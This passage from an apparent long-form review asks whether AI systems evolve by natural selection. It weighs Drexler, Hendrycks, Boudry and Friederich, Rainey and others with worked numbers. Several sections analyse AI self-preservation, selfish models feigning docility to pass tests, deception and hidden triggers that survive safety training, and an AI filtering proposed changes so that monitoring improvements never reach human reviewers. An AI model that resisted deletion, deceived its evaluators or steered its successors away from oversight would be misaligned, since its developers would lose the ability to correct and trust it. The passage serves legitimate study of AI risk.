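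Drexler's conclusion therefore needs more than the claim that selection acts on parts. The parts must also be able to spread without the particular agent that contains them. AI parts usually can, as the four levels he lists show:

| Level | What developers vary | How they test it | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The numbers inside a model | Error on training tasks | The adjusted numbers |
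| Architecture | The layout of the model's mathematical function | How efficiently models with that layout learn, and how well they perform | The design |
| Training procedure | The methods and settings used in training | Whether it reliably produces useful models | The procedure, usually as code |
| Data | The examples included in training | How models trained on them behave | The dataset |

The parameters do not quite belong in this table, because gradient descent involves no competing models. At the other three levels, developers compare competing candidates, and the trained models are often as disposable as Arnold's microbes. A laboratory might train 50 small models to choose between two architectures, keep the architecture that scores better, and delete all 50 models. If one of those models resisted deletion, its architecture would be no more likely to be chosen unless the resistance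 also affected the scores.

An unwanted trait could still enter at the fifth step. Even if developers don't reward persistence, a trait can spread when it goes along with something they do reward. Drexler's argument removes one strong reason to expect self-preservation, the one that applies to the salmon, but it doesn't rule out that self-preservation is sometimes linked to good scores.

Drexler adds that it is often unclear what counts as "the system". Developers increasingly build compound AI systems, which combine several models with search tools and ordinary code. One such system may start dozens of models for a brief task and then stop them all. An animal has to stay alive continuously, repair itself and act in the world. An AI system doesn't have to do any of these, since people can build it, update it from outside and run it only when they need it.

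### The 2019 report on AI services

Some of these ideas go back to Drexler (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the single self-improving agent that many writers had imagined. Many systems would each do a certain kind of task, such as translating, designing or checking, and some would develop new services. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, without any of them needing goals beyond its task.

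The report includes a table that compares evolved and engineered systems. It describes living things as distinct organisms whose success is measured by reproductive fitness, and AI as "systems of components" whose success is measured by fitness for purpose. Self-modification, continuous existence and action in the world are necessary for organisms but optional for AI. New abilities come from evolution in living things and from research and development in AI. Drexler's later essay, *The Resource Frame*, repeats almost all of this but claims that selection operates in AI development too, on different things and by different standards. This is a better reply to Hendrycks, who never denied that engineers design AI systems.

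In the 2019 report, Drexler also conceded that "evolutionary pressures can engender the emergence of powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems", and gave our own ancestors as an example. He concluded that harmful agent-like behaviour might emerge in AI unintentionally and that this was a real concern. He also stated that his model was partly a description of AI development and partly a recommendation. People can build AI out of separate services, but there is no guarantee that they will.

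### Replacing one part of an assistant

Suppose a company sells a research assistant with three parts. A planner divides each question into steps, a retriever finds documents, and a checker compares the draft answer with the documents. The company tests two new planners, A and B, with the same retriever and checker on the same 200 questions. The assistant answers 140 correctly with the old planner, 152 with A and 164 with B. The company installs B and keeps the existing retriever and checker.

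The customers would probably say that their assistant has survived and improved. It has the same name and still has their files. The retriever and checker are the same programs. The old planner is gone from this product, but if 50 other products use it, its population has fallen only from 51 to 50. If B is an adjusted version of the old planner, the old planner has also left a successor. The name, the programs and the line of planners all have different histories, so the question of whether "the AI" survived has no single answer.

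The company compared three planners and kept the best, so there was selection among planners. There was no selection among assistants, because the company had only one. The retriever and checker were never compared with alternatives either, and stayed because nobody tried to replace them.

This example fits Drexler's account well, but two changes to it reveal difficulties. First, the ranking of the planners may depend on the other parts. With a stricter checker, A might get 170 and B only 158, because B takes shortcuts that the old checker missed. The company would then have found only the best planner for the old checker. Biologists face the same problem with enzymes. *Considering Metabolic Context in Enzyme Evolution and Design* notes that directed evolution inside cells necessarily takes the surrounding cell into account, so an enzyme that does well in one cell may be less useful in another.

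Second, a part can have a selfish trait. Suppose the old planner writes its plans in an unusual format and the retriever has come to depend on it. The new planners use an ordinary format, so A now gets 110 right and B gets 120. The company keeps the old planner, even though B would be better after a week's work on the retriever. The unusual format helps the old planner spread in place of a better rival, without any intent. Lewontin's moulds, in which a harmful mutation multiplied inside its host, also show that selection among parts can harm the whole. The company can avoid the problem if its comparison takes into account the work needed to adapt the retriever, but somebody has to notice the format first.

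### Whole models and agents

Customers choose complete assistants rather than planners, and developers release, copy and withdraw complete models. Selection therefore acts on whole systems as well as parts, so Drexler's phrase "not whole systems" seems too strong. He writes in the same essay that people also choose and deploy systems according to how useful they are.

Selection on wholes can spread parts that nobody would have chosen separately. Two rival assistants might each have 100 business customers. The first assistant has an excellent planner and a poor checker, while the second has a mediocre planner and a good checker. If customers care most about planning, the first might grow to 160 customers and the second shrink to 40. The poor checker would then be four times as common as the good one. A cheater's mutations would spread in the same way if chemists copied the whole cell.

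This may not last, because the second company can imitate its rival's planner and keep its own checker. The more easily developers can take systems apart and recombine their parts, the less each part depends on the success of the product it came in. Animals can't exchange parts this way. In Drexler's example, bats will never share the wings that birds evolved.

His stronger reply is that even when people select a whole assistant, they select it for being useful or pleasing, and it doesn't have to protect itself to be either. He compares AI to domestic animals in this respect. He does not conclude that AI is safe, since systems selected to please people may do serious harm by pleasing them, which is a different danger from a machine that fights to stay alive.

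One half of Drexler's claim is therefore stronger than the other. Developers plainly do select parts, but they and their customers also select wholes. Selecting for task performance protects people in both cases. That protection would be gone if customers kept an assistant because they could no longer get rid of it, whether selection acted on parts or wholes.

### Agents with long memories

An agent that runs for years could become hard to replace in this way. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has learned over two years which suppliers deliver late and which managers must approve which purchases. A new model might reason better but would lack this information. The company keeps the old agent, and when it opens a second office, it copies the agent together with its memory. The model, memory and tools have now spread as a package, and the copy is something like the agent's offspring.

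Drexler agrees that persistent memory and accumulated skills will be valuable, but argues that they do not require a persistent individual. His example is fleet learning, in which many copies of a system share what they have learned. When one self-driving car meets an unfamiliar kind of junction, its developer can use the data to update every car. The knowledge persists even if the first car is scrapped, and wanting to avoid being scrapped does not make any car better at driving.

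The purchasing agent could work similarly. If the company stores the memory in a form that any model can read, it can replace the model and keep the knowledge. But if only the original model can use the memory, the company has to keep or replace the two together, and traits that make them harder to separate will help both persist. One such trait might be writing notes that other models have trouble interpreting.

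Drexler goes further and says that a "self" with a drive to preserve itself is not even useful for performing tasks. This is plausible for short tasks. On a task that takes months, an agent may do better if it avoids interruptions and keeps backups, and a developer who rewards completed work may end up rewarding those habits. Even then, the task requires only that *some* system finish the work, so a developer could reward an agent for leaving good instructions for its replacement. This is a design choice, and the convenience of keeping one familiar agent discourages it.

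### How separate replicators become one individual

Evolution has many times combined parts that once reproduced separately into new wholes, in events biologists call major evolutionary transitions in individuality. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) lists the standard cases: genes joined to form chromosomes, two simple cells merged to form the complex cell from which animals and plants descend, single cells formed multicellular organisms, and some insects formed colonies. After each transition, selection acted on the new whole, and its parts lost much of their independence; a liver cell, for example, cannot leave the body and reproduce on its own.

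Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which the parts are related, from egalitarian ones, in which they are not. The body had a fraternal origin because it develops from related cells, while the complex cell had an egalitarian origin because it came from two unrelated microbes. A team of copies of the same AI model would resemble the fraternal case, and an assistant with a planner and a checker from different developers would resemble the egalitarian one.

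It is hard to explain how a transition starts, because a group cannot evolve by natural selection until it reproduces, so selection among groups cannot be the original cause of group reproduction. Rainey argues that the surroundings can make groups reproduce at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines microbes in a pond that need to cling to reeds near the surface to get oxygen. Each reed holds a separate mat of microbes that descends from a single cell. When a mat becomes too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat may drift over and start a new one. The mats now vary, leave offspring and resemble their parents, although nothing the microbes did brought this about. Over time, selection among mats can favour cells that help their mat last and spread.

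Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested such an arrangement in an experiment for Rainey's paper. They put equal numbers of red and green bacteria, identical apart from their fluorescent colour, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose the 30 wells closest to an even mixture and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. The mixtures became uneven because a sample of 100 cells from an even mixture will often contain 45 or 55 red ones by chance, and because the green bacteria grew faster. After 35 rounds, green had taken over completely in a comparison group where the researchers chose the wells at random, but both colours remained where they selected for an even mixture.

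The experiment shows that selection on wholes can overcome selection among parts, but it is not an example of bacteria turning into a new individual. People did all the sampling and copying, and the two colours of bacteria had not evolved any way of staying together. Rainey cites mathematical models in which ways of staying together do evolve and keep working after outside control ends.

For AI, the important choice is what people copy. If a company ranks ten teams of agents and copies the best teams whole, it is treating them as the researchers treated their wells. A planner will then spread only if its team does, so selection will favour planners that help their own team, including ones that work badly with outsiders. If the company instead picks the best planner from all ten teams, the planners remain separate units of selection. The company could make either choice without intending to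 create a new kind of individual.

### Combinations of people and AI

Rainey thinks people could become parts of such an individual. His simplest example is a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and requiring parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Children would then inherit the contents of their parents' devices as well as their genes. If some combinations of person and device led to more children than others, selection could act on the combination. In 2023 he called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable".

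That seems too confident. The devices in a family would have to remain more like one another than like other people's devices, and a human generation lasts 25 years or more. If a developer updates every device several times a year, very little of what a parent's device learned may remain by the time a grandchild gets a copy. Rainey himself doubts that the information could stay free of outside influence, though he worries that governments or religious groups would use it to control people.

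Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls the subject speculative and describes three routes. In one, AI systems persist and change the conditions of human life but do not reproduce. He thinks present language models broadly fit this description, which agrees with Drexler's view that they are not like organisms. In another, AI systems reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people. In the third, parents pass AI on to their children, as in the devices example.

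"Autogenic" means that the new part arises within a lineage rather than through a merger with outsiders. Rainey notes that something an organism produces can also escape from it. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils pass from one animal to another, and their cells have become lineages that long outlive the first animal. He warns that we may overlook a similar change in AI because we made it and are used to thinking of it as a tool.

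His most realistic example is a business. Businesses compete and differ from one another, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new town and hire new staff to work with it. The new business would resemble the old one, and businesses that produced the most branches would become more common. Employees would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines. This requires no change in human reproduction and could happen much faster than the inheritance of devices through families. The parts of the AI system would also share a fate, because they would be copied with the business.

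Rainey adds that those who begin a transition do not necessarily end up in charge. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one became the source of the nucleus, which holds most of the genes, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their own genes. People might likewise become necessary but subordinate parts of a whole they created. The comparison shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is. Unlike the microbes, the owners of a business can see what they are copying and decide to stop.

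### Self-preservation without selection for it

AI systems might also behave like animals because they imitate people, which Drexler calls mimicry. Language models learn from human writing, and people write a great deal about wanting to live, gain power and defeat their rivals. A model that learns to continue such writing can learn to behave the same way. Natural selection on our ancestors can therefore influence AI systems through human writing, even if the systems themselves never competed to survive.

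This makes his argument about selection less important in practice. An agent that copies itself to another computer to avoid deletion causes much the same problem for its owner even if it is imitating a character in a novel. Mimicry could also supply the variation that Hendrycks's argument needs. If some agents imitate survival-seeking people more often than others do, and those agents are harder to remove, selection can make the behaviour more common whatever its origin.

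Drexler replies by distinguishing two kinds of agency. Foundational agency is built into an organism because all its abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Contingent agency comes from particular conditions or choices, so developers can reduce it by changing those conditions. The sources he lists include mimicry, designs that maintain a goal over time, the pursuit of profit by companies or AI systems, and reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a model according to the rewards its actions receive. He points out that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play.

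The distinction is useful because it directs attention to causes that people can change. But contingent agency may still be hard to remove. Drexler says that behaviour learned by imitation depends on context, which could make it harder to find. A model might show no sign of self-preservation in a thousand ordinary tests, then show it in an unusual situation that resembles a story in its training data. People can also change foundational drives to some extent. Drexler's examples of domestic animals include cattle bred for docility.

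Drexler gives a similar reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal if it doesn't exist. He accepts the reasoning but says it applies only to systems that act on final goals. A system that answers a question and stops has no future plans that deletion would interrupt. For larger projects, he recommends dividing the work as organisations do. Some AI systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, people would choose among them, and further systems would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. Each system could be highly intelligent without controlling the whole project.

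Drexler also claims that his opponents have the harder case to prove, because they must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs to show only that some safe designs exist. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence always brings a drive to survive, but it is not enough against Hendrycks, who argues that competition will lead companies to choose dangerous designs even if safe ones are available. But Drexler maintained in his 2019 report that competition gives companies little incentive to hand over strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight of design work adds value rather than hindering it.

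## Does human control over copying make AI evolution a form of breeding?

A company's staff decide what to copy, whether they are selecting planners or whole assistants. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this control. They agree that AI systems competing in the wild for many generations would probably become selfish, but they deny that competition between companies amounts to competition in the wild.

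### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions give a yes-or-no answer, but some populations meet them much more fully than others. In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith therefore compared populations along several dimensions, treating each population as a point in what he called a Darwinian space. Wild animals are near one corner, where selection can build complicated adaptations out of many small improvements. Marginal cases, which technically meet the conditions but behave quite differently, are farther away.

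One dimension is the accuracy of copying. If offspring barely resemble their parents, a useful trait disappears soon after it arises, and if every copy is perfect, no new traits arise. Another is how smoothly success depends on traits. A population can improve step by step where a small change usually makes a small difference, but it will get stuck where almost any small change is disastrous. A third is how far an individual's success depends on its own traits. An antelope that outruns a lion survives because it is fast, but one that escapes a lightning strike survives by luck, which its offspring can't inherit. Similarly, a mediocre AI model may have many successors because its developer is rich or it comes installed on a popular phone.

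Boudry and Friederich also consider the degree to which intelligent agents direct the process, which they see as the most important difference between AI and wild animals. People can direct variation by designing new versions, and selection by choosing which ones to keep. Boudry and Friederich think control over selection matters more. For example, plant breeders sometimes bombard seeds with radiation to cause random mutations, but they still decide which plants to grow again.

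The following table applies these ideas to four populations.

| | Wild animals | Dogs | Computer viruses | Current AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same, but breeders choose the pairs | Mostly programmers, though some viruses alter their own code | Developers, with growing help from AI |
| Usual size of changes | Small | Small | Anything from an edit to a rewrite | Anything from an adjustment to a redesign |
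| Source of inherited traits | Parents | Parents | The copied virus, and code that authors borrow | Earlier models, including rivals' |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and mating | Mainly the breeder | How well the virus spreads and avoids deletion | Developers' tests and customers' choices |

Variation in dogs is undirected, but people choose which dogs breed. A computer virus is usually designed by a person, but nobody decides which copies will spread. Boudry and Friederich class most of these viruses as marginal cases because their copies don't vary. People direct both variation and selection in AI models, so these models are farther from wild animals than dogs or computer viruses are.

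A system far from the Darwinian corner is less likely to evolve harmful traits by natural selection, as wild animals did, but it can still be dangerous. For example, a virus that never mutates can shut down a hospital.

### Domestication and docility

Biologists most often define a domesticated population as one in which people decide which animals breed. Animals that escape and breed on their own have gone feral. The boundary is gradual. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists consider them only partly domesticated.

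By this test, Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4, which did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. Developers sometimes run an evolutionary search inside a computer, but they decide when to start and stop it and what to do with the winner.

Breeding can produce docility by the same mechanism that produces aggression in the wild. Suppose 20 out of 100 dogs bite people. Owners breed from all 80 gentle dogs but only 2 of the biters, and puppies take after their parents. If each dog that breeds has the same number of puppies, biters will make up 2 out of every 82 dogs in the next generation, or about 2.4%. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, because the dogs vary in temperament, they inherit it, and it affects how many puppies they have.

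Docility can also be a very successful way to reproduce. Cattle have become numerous without overpowering farmers, and Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals on Earth.

The authors expect developers to withdraw or retrain AI systems that seem selfish, deceitful or hungry for power, much as owners deal with dogs that bite. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicts that a system that fails to do what we want will "soon die out" while those that serve us slightly better multiply. This kind of selection depends on whether people can recognise the unwanted trait and are willing to give up a profitable system that has it.

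### Hendrycks's two meanings of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich's charge that Hendrycks switches from the wide sense of "natural selection" to the blind one is easiest to follow with his argument written out in steps:

1. Any population that varies, inherits traits and differs in fitness undergoes natural selection.
2. AI systems will meet these conditions.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
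4. Therefore, AI systems will tend to become selfish.

The first step uses "natural selection" in the wide sense, but the evidence for the third step comes mostly from wild animals. If the term has the wide meaning throughout, dogs are a counterexample to the third step. If it means blind selection throughout, Hendrycks hasn't shown that AI systems will undergo it. The argument needs another premise, either that selection by people also favours selfishness or that people will lose control of selection.

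This is a good objection to the general argument, but Hendrycks also makes more specific arguments. In one of his examples, a company tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, and rivals copy the AI because it makes money, without needing to know why it does. People are doing the selecting here, so the argument doesn't need a premise about wild animals. Boudry and Friederich answer this kind of argument by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition, so the disagreement depends on what customers, regulators and courts reward.

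The paper also overstates its case when it calls meekness and obedience "the very opposite of selfishness". A perfectly obedient assistant might still meet Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness if it charmed its users into neglecting their friends.

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". The outcome of breeding depends on what the breeder wants. Some people bred pit bull terriers and Rottweilers to be aggressive, and dogs like these sometimes attack their owners. Similarly, an army that repeatedly selected the most lethal drones would completely control their reproduction, so the drones would be domesticated by definition.

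### Could a selfish AI pretend to be docile?

Unlike a dog being bred, an advanced AI might know what people are selecting for. Boudry and Friederich expect companies to build systems that understand what they are, how people trained them and how they affect the world, because this "situational awareness" will make them more useful. A selfish system that understood the selection criteria could behave well until people stopped testing it.

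The authors reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so an argument that uses such deception to explain selfishness may be circular. They add that a Darwinian explanation needs a gradual build-up, with each generation slightly more selfish than the last and developers failing at every stage to notice and respond effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. A single system might still deceive everyone and cause a catastrophe. This would not be evolution, though they concede that the distinction would matter little to the victims.

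The charge of circularity is weak, because mimicry could produce the first selfish behaviour and selection would then only have to spread it. The reply about gradual build-up is stronger. Suppose that, of 1,000 variants of a model, 800 are docile, 190 are openly selfish, and 10 are selfish but hide it. A test that removes all 190 openly selfish variants raises the hidden ones' share from 1% to 1.2% (10 of 810). Their share will not rise further, because they pass the test no more often than the docile ones do.

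The hidden variants need some further advantage to take over. If their willingness to cheat gives them 10% more successors than docile variants in each generation, they will make up about 59% of the population after 50 generations, or twelve and a half years with a new generation every three months. Developers would have many chances to notice, but each test would have to catch what earlier tests had missed.

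### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not think breeding will necessarily keep AI under control. Boudry answered their objections at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and then sent the journal a shorter commentary, to which they replied in July.

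Their main objection is that animal breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily people can control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, so they are "closing the very gap that enables human control". A farmer can keep a bull in a field because the bull doesn't understand the gate, but a breeding programme that selected bulls for solving puzzles might eventually produce one that understands how to open it.

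The claim about animals is only partly true. Breeders selected dogs for obedience as well as for colour, and obedience affects control directly. In its press release about the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals easier to control. But no breeder has tried to make an animal as intelligent as its owner, so we can't tell from the history of breeding whether animals would stay obedient if one did.

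Boudry replies with the example of chess computers. People have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance does not automatically come with intelligence, and that either someone has to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

Chess programs do show that greater ability in one field need not produce a wish to escape, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that finds security flaws in order to fix them could use the same skill to break out of a restricted computer. Müller and colleagues are mainly concerned with what systems will be able to do, and Boudry with what they will want. If an agent acts against its owner for any reason, greater ability makes it harder to stop.

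The Price equation gives a more exact version of the question. Let c be a model's capability and k the percentage of stop instructions that it obeys. Suppose fitness depends only on capability, so that w/w̄ = 1 + β(c − c̄), where β is positive and measures how strongly developers favour capable models. Selection then changes average obedience by

Cov(w/w̄, k) = β Cov(c, k)

If capability and obedience are unrelated, the covariance is zero and selection for capability doesn't change average obedience, as with chess. If more capable models tend to be less obedient, average obedience will fall even though nobody is selecting against it. Suppose three equally common models obey 99%, 98% and 97% of stop instructions, and the least obedient is the most capable. If they have 1, 2 and 3 successors respectively, and each successor is like its parent, average obedience drops from 98% to about 97.7%.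 Repeated selection could seriously reduce obedience if new variants kept showing the same association.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how selection for one trait can ruin another. In its experiment, 20 AI agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents all used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one for every token (a word or part of a word) it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one whose prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

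Over ten runs, average use fell from 309 tokens per problem to 160, as the researchers expected. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although the market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. The model needed tokens to work through a problem, but the surviving prompts contained instructions not to, such as "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy rose to 94% in another market, where tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500 units. When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts therefore did not cause the drop in accuracy in the market that charged for tokens.

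No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback, so none could have been scheming. But Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose two traits they knew were linked, so their result doesn't show that capability and disobedience are linked too. The result also suggests a remedy, since a breeder who noticed the fall in accuracy could start charging for wrong answers.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) repeats the claim that usefulness trades off against controllability, but it does not measure the trade-off or discuss chess. Boudry has not explained why a result about chess should hold for agents that write software and deal with people. To settle the matter, someone would have to measure usefulness and controllability in many models of different ability.

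### Many breeders

Boudry and Friederich write mostly about developers, but other people also select AI systems. Some companies release models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, change them and share the result. Müller and colleagues argue that users, hobbyists and competitors then affect which versions spread, and that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may later select versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may select versions that get past filters.

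Boudry answers that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of farmers and owners created medieval crops and most breeds of dog through their own choices, many of them unconscious, without a central programme. Their different aims produced many kinds of dog, and Boudry thinks varied human preferences would likewise make AI systems less likely to all become selfish. If a company selects a model for being addictive, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as with cigarettes, and not from blind evolution.

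He is right that having many selectors is not the same as having none. But variety among selectors protects people only where the selectors' preferences differ. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists each want a different personality in a chatbot, but all are annoyed by refusals, and each copies whichever version refuses least. The personalities will diverge, but what Darwin would have called unconscious selection will make refusals rarer in nearly every line, including refusals to help with crimes.

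Blaming human intentions also doesn't solve the practical problem. If one laboratory selects for docility and 50 other groups undo its work, no one controls the population, even though every copy is under some breeder's control. Müller and colleagues recommend centralised human control over AI reproduction, which according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research "needs to be absolute and complete". It is hard to see how anyone could achieve this for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The July reply does not discuss this again, so Boudry's comparison with medieval breeders remains unanswered.

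The researchers ask for complete control because they believe partial control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The comparison fits some kinds of control better than others. An antibiotic kills every bacterium except the resistant ones, which can then multiply without competition. A safety test also lets through models that are really docile, and if developers build the next generation from those, escape brings no special advantage. The comparison becomes much closer once a system can copy itself outside human control.

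### Failures that tests miss

Müller and colleagues argue in their July reply that people will have to evaluate complex AI systems by their "phenotype", biologists' term for an organism's observable traits. Developers will watch how a system behaves without fully understanding why, which makes it difficult to rule out rare but catastrophic failures.

Boudry and Friederich had anticipated part of this. They compared opaque AI systems to crops and animals bred before modern genetics, when breeders did not know how inheritance worked at the molecular level. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. But breeders still selected for traits they wanted, so their ignorance did not make the selection blind. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry gives the same answer to the July reply and admits that selecting only by behaviour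 is "not without risk".

This answers the suggestion that opacity would turn breeding into blind selection, but not the point about rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem, and would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will fail this way about 100 times daily. A dog with a rare and dangerous quirk usually threatens only the people around it, whereas a developer may run the same model for millions of people at once. Boudry has not addressed this difference in scale.

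The two sides also disagree about deception. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems already deceive people and that hidden triggers, cues that set off unwanted behaviour, can survive ordinary safety training. Boudry attributed the apparent deception to mimicry, which is also how Drexler explains apparent self-preservation. He added that deception harms a model's prospects because laboratories retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later releases.

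The July reply argues that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. A system might use this leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce. In response, Boudry says that real deception has to serve some interest of the deceiver. A moth with misleading wing markings has no conscious intentions, but its genes become more common if the markings fool birds. He claims that a language model's propagation, by contrast, does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

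This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier claim. If laboratories select against models they catch deceiving people, a model that deceives them successfully is more likely to leave successors than one that fails. Boudry does accept that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precautions have downsides too. He blames opposition to nuclear energy for tens of thousands of early deaths from pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead. But he accepts that a risk to civilisation might justify stricter rules, and he supports a ban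 on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. The two sides disagree more about how likely the danger is than about this ban.

### When AI helps to design its successors

Breeding requires a breeder, and AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. In May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from less than 10% before February 2025. In one safety research project, AI agents proposed the hypotheses and designed and ran all the experiments. They closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week.

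Favaro and Clark reported that people still supplied the goal in engineering work but no longer needed to supply the method. People also chose the research problems, judged whether to trust the results, and decided when to abandon an approach. No AI could yet design and develop its own successor without human help. By September, leading laboratories were saying that autonomous improvement was near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

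AI systems can remain domesticated even when AI writes their code. Arnold neither chose nor understood the mutations that improved her enzymes, but she kept control by choosing which genes to copy. A laboratory that lets Claude write its code can keep the same kind of control. Boudry makes this point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which versions have successors.

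But control over selection can also pass to AI gradually. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 changes to a model each week and the staff have time to examine only 50, so they ask another AI to pick the 50 most promising. The staff still approve every change that goes into the model, but the AI has already rejected 950 that no person looked at. If it tends to discard changes that would make AI systems easier to monitor, the staff may never learn that such changes were proposed.

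Boudry and Friederich argue that even if AI took over the process completely, selection wouldn't be blind, because an intelligent AI would plan its successors according to explicit criteria. They ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a "bumbling process" of unguided evolution when it could design what it wanted. This is plausible, but AI control would remove the reason for expecting docility. Dogs became docile because the people who bred them wanted docile dogs. An AI breeder might want something else, and its foresight would help it get what it wanted.

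*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare Darwinian evolution with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, and with evolution that agents direct themselves. It concludes that if the criterion for selection is mistaken, more powerful AI systems may reach the behaviour it favours sooner, without correcting the mistake. It therefore recommends independent scrutiny of the criteria, so that AI systems are not the only judges of their own improvements.

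Outsiders know little about how far laboratories have delegated these decisions. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described an October report on the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as a rare look at their work. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem is of little use to regulators without measurable thresholds. The share of code written by AI would be a poor threshold, because it measures who supplies the variation rather than who selects from it. Regulators would learn more from knowing how many changes reach a new model without human review, who wrote the tests that those changes passed, and whether anyone outside the development team can stop a release.

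## How do variation and inheritance in AI differ from those in living things?

Selection can act only on the variants that exist and the traits they pass on, no matter who decides what to copy. Living things vary mainly through small copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes, and their young inherit almost nothing that their parents learned. Developers can copy an AI system exactly, redesign it in one step and pass on whatever it has learned. Some of these differences weaken selection, while others speed it up or change which traits it favours.

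### Copying accuracy

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for a variant with an advantage to persist. Suppose a sequence of L symbols leaves σ times as many copies as its rivals, and each symbol has a chance q of being right in the copy. The chance that a whole copy is perfect is then q multiplied by itself L times, or q^L. If we ignore the rare errors that restore the original, the sequence gains on its rivals by a factor of σq^L in each generation. It therefore persists only if

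σq^L > 1

This limit is the error threshold. With 1,000 symbols and one error per 1,000 symbols, about 37% of copies are perfect, so σ must exceed about 2.7. At the same error rate, only 14% of copies of a sequence twice as long would be perfect, and σ would have to exceed 7.4. Long sequences therefore need very accurate copying. Boudry and Friederich note that DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 letters, and that proofreading and repair reduce the rate at least a hundredfold.

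Computers copy information far more accurately than living things do. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits. If one bit in a million billion were copied wrongly, only about one copy in 625 would contain any error, and a routine check would usually find it. With so few errors, a model like this could persist with hardly any advantage over its rivals.

Exact copying removes an obstacle to natural selection, but it also removes the variation that selection needs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says that self-copying machines cannot evolve by natural selection without some inexactness in what they pass on. New variants of AI systems therefore have to come from training, editing and design.

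Inaccurate copying also favours organisms that tolerate errors. Suppose one type of virus leaves 10 offspring, 80% of them too damaged to reproduce, while another leaves 4, with 10% damaged. The first averages 2 working offspring and the second 3.6, so the second spreads faster. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because the more successful type occupies a low, broad hill on a graph of fitness rather than a tall, narrow peak. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Exact copying frees AI models from this pressure, but a weaker form may return when developers adjust them, because a model that loses its other skills whenever someone trains it for a new task is a poor starting point for later versions.

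### Undirected and directed variation

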